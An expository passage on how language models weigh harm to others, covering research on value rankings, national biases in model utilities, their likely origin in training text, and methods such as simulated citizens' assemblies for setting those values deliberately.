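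Models may also influence how much weight users give to others. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) gave three models everyday dilemmas and found that all three consistently ranked benevolence and connection last, below exploration and growth. The dilemmas were about people's own lives, but an assistant with the same tendency might favour a user's ambitions over the people around them.

### Where the weights come from

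No developer is known to have deliberately trained a model to value one Japanese life as much as ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that such values come mostly from the text on which models train, because the utilities of models from different companies become more similar as the models get larger. Trhlik and colleagues also attribute the effect of context to early training on text, since it appears in models from three countries. If they are right, the weight a model gives to harm to others is an unintended result of which texts were available for training.

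Developers can try to set the weights deliberately. *Accounting for Context* describes one method, which is to ask people about simulated dilemmas, infer a reward function for each person and combine the results. The share of people who favour a moral view then serves as the credence in it, which raises the same problem as taking probabilities from surveys of economists.

Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. They created profiles of its members from US census data and used a language model to simulate their views. The retraining reduced the model's political bias, including in situations that weren't in its training data. It also replaced values nobody had chosen with values people could inspect and dispute. But an assembly drawn from the US population is a poor judge of how much weight to give harm to foreigners.
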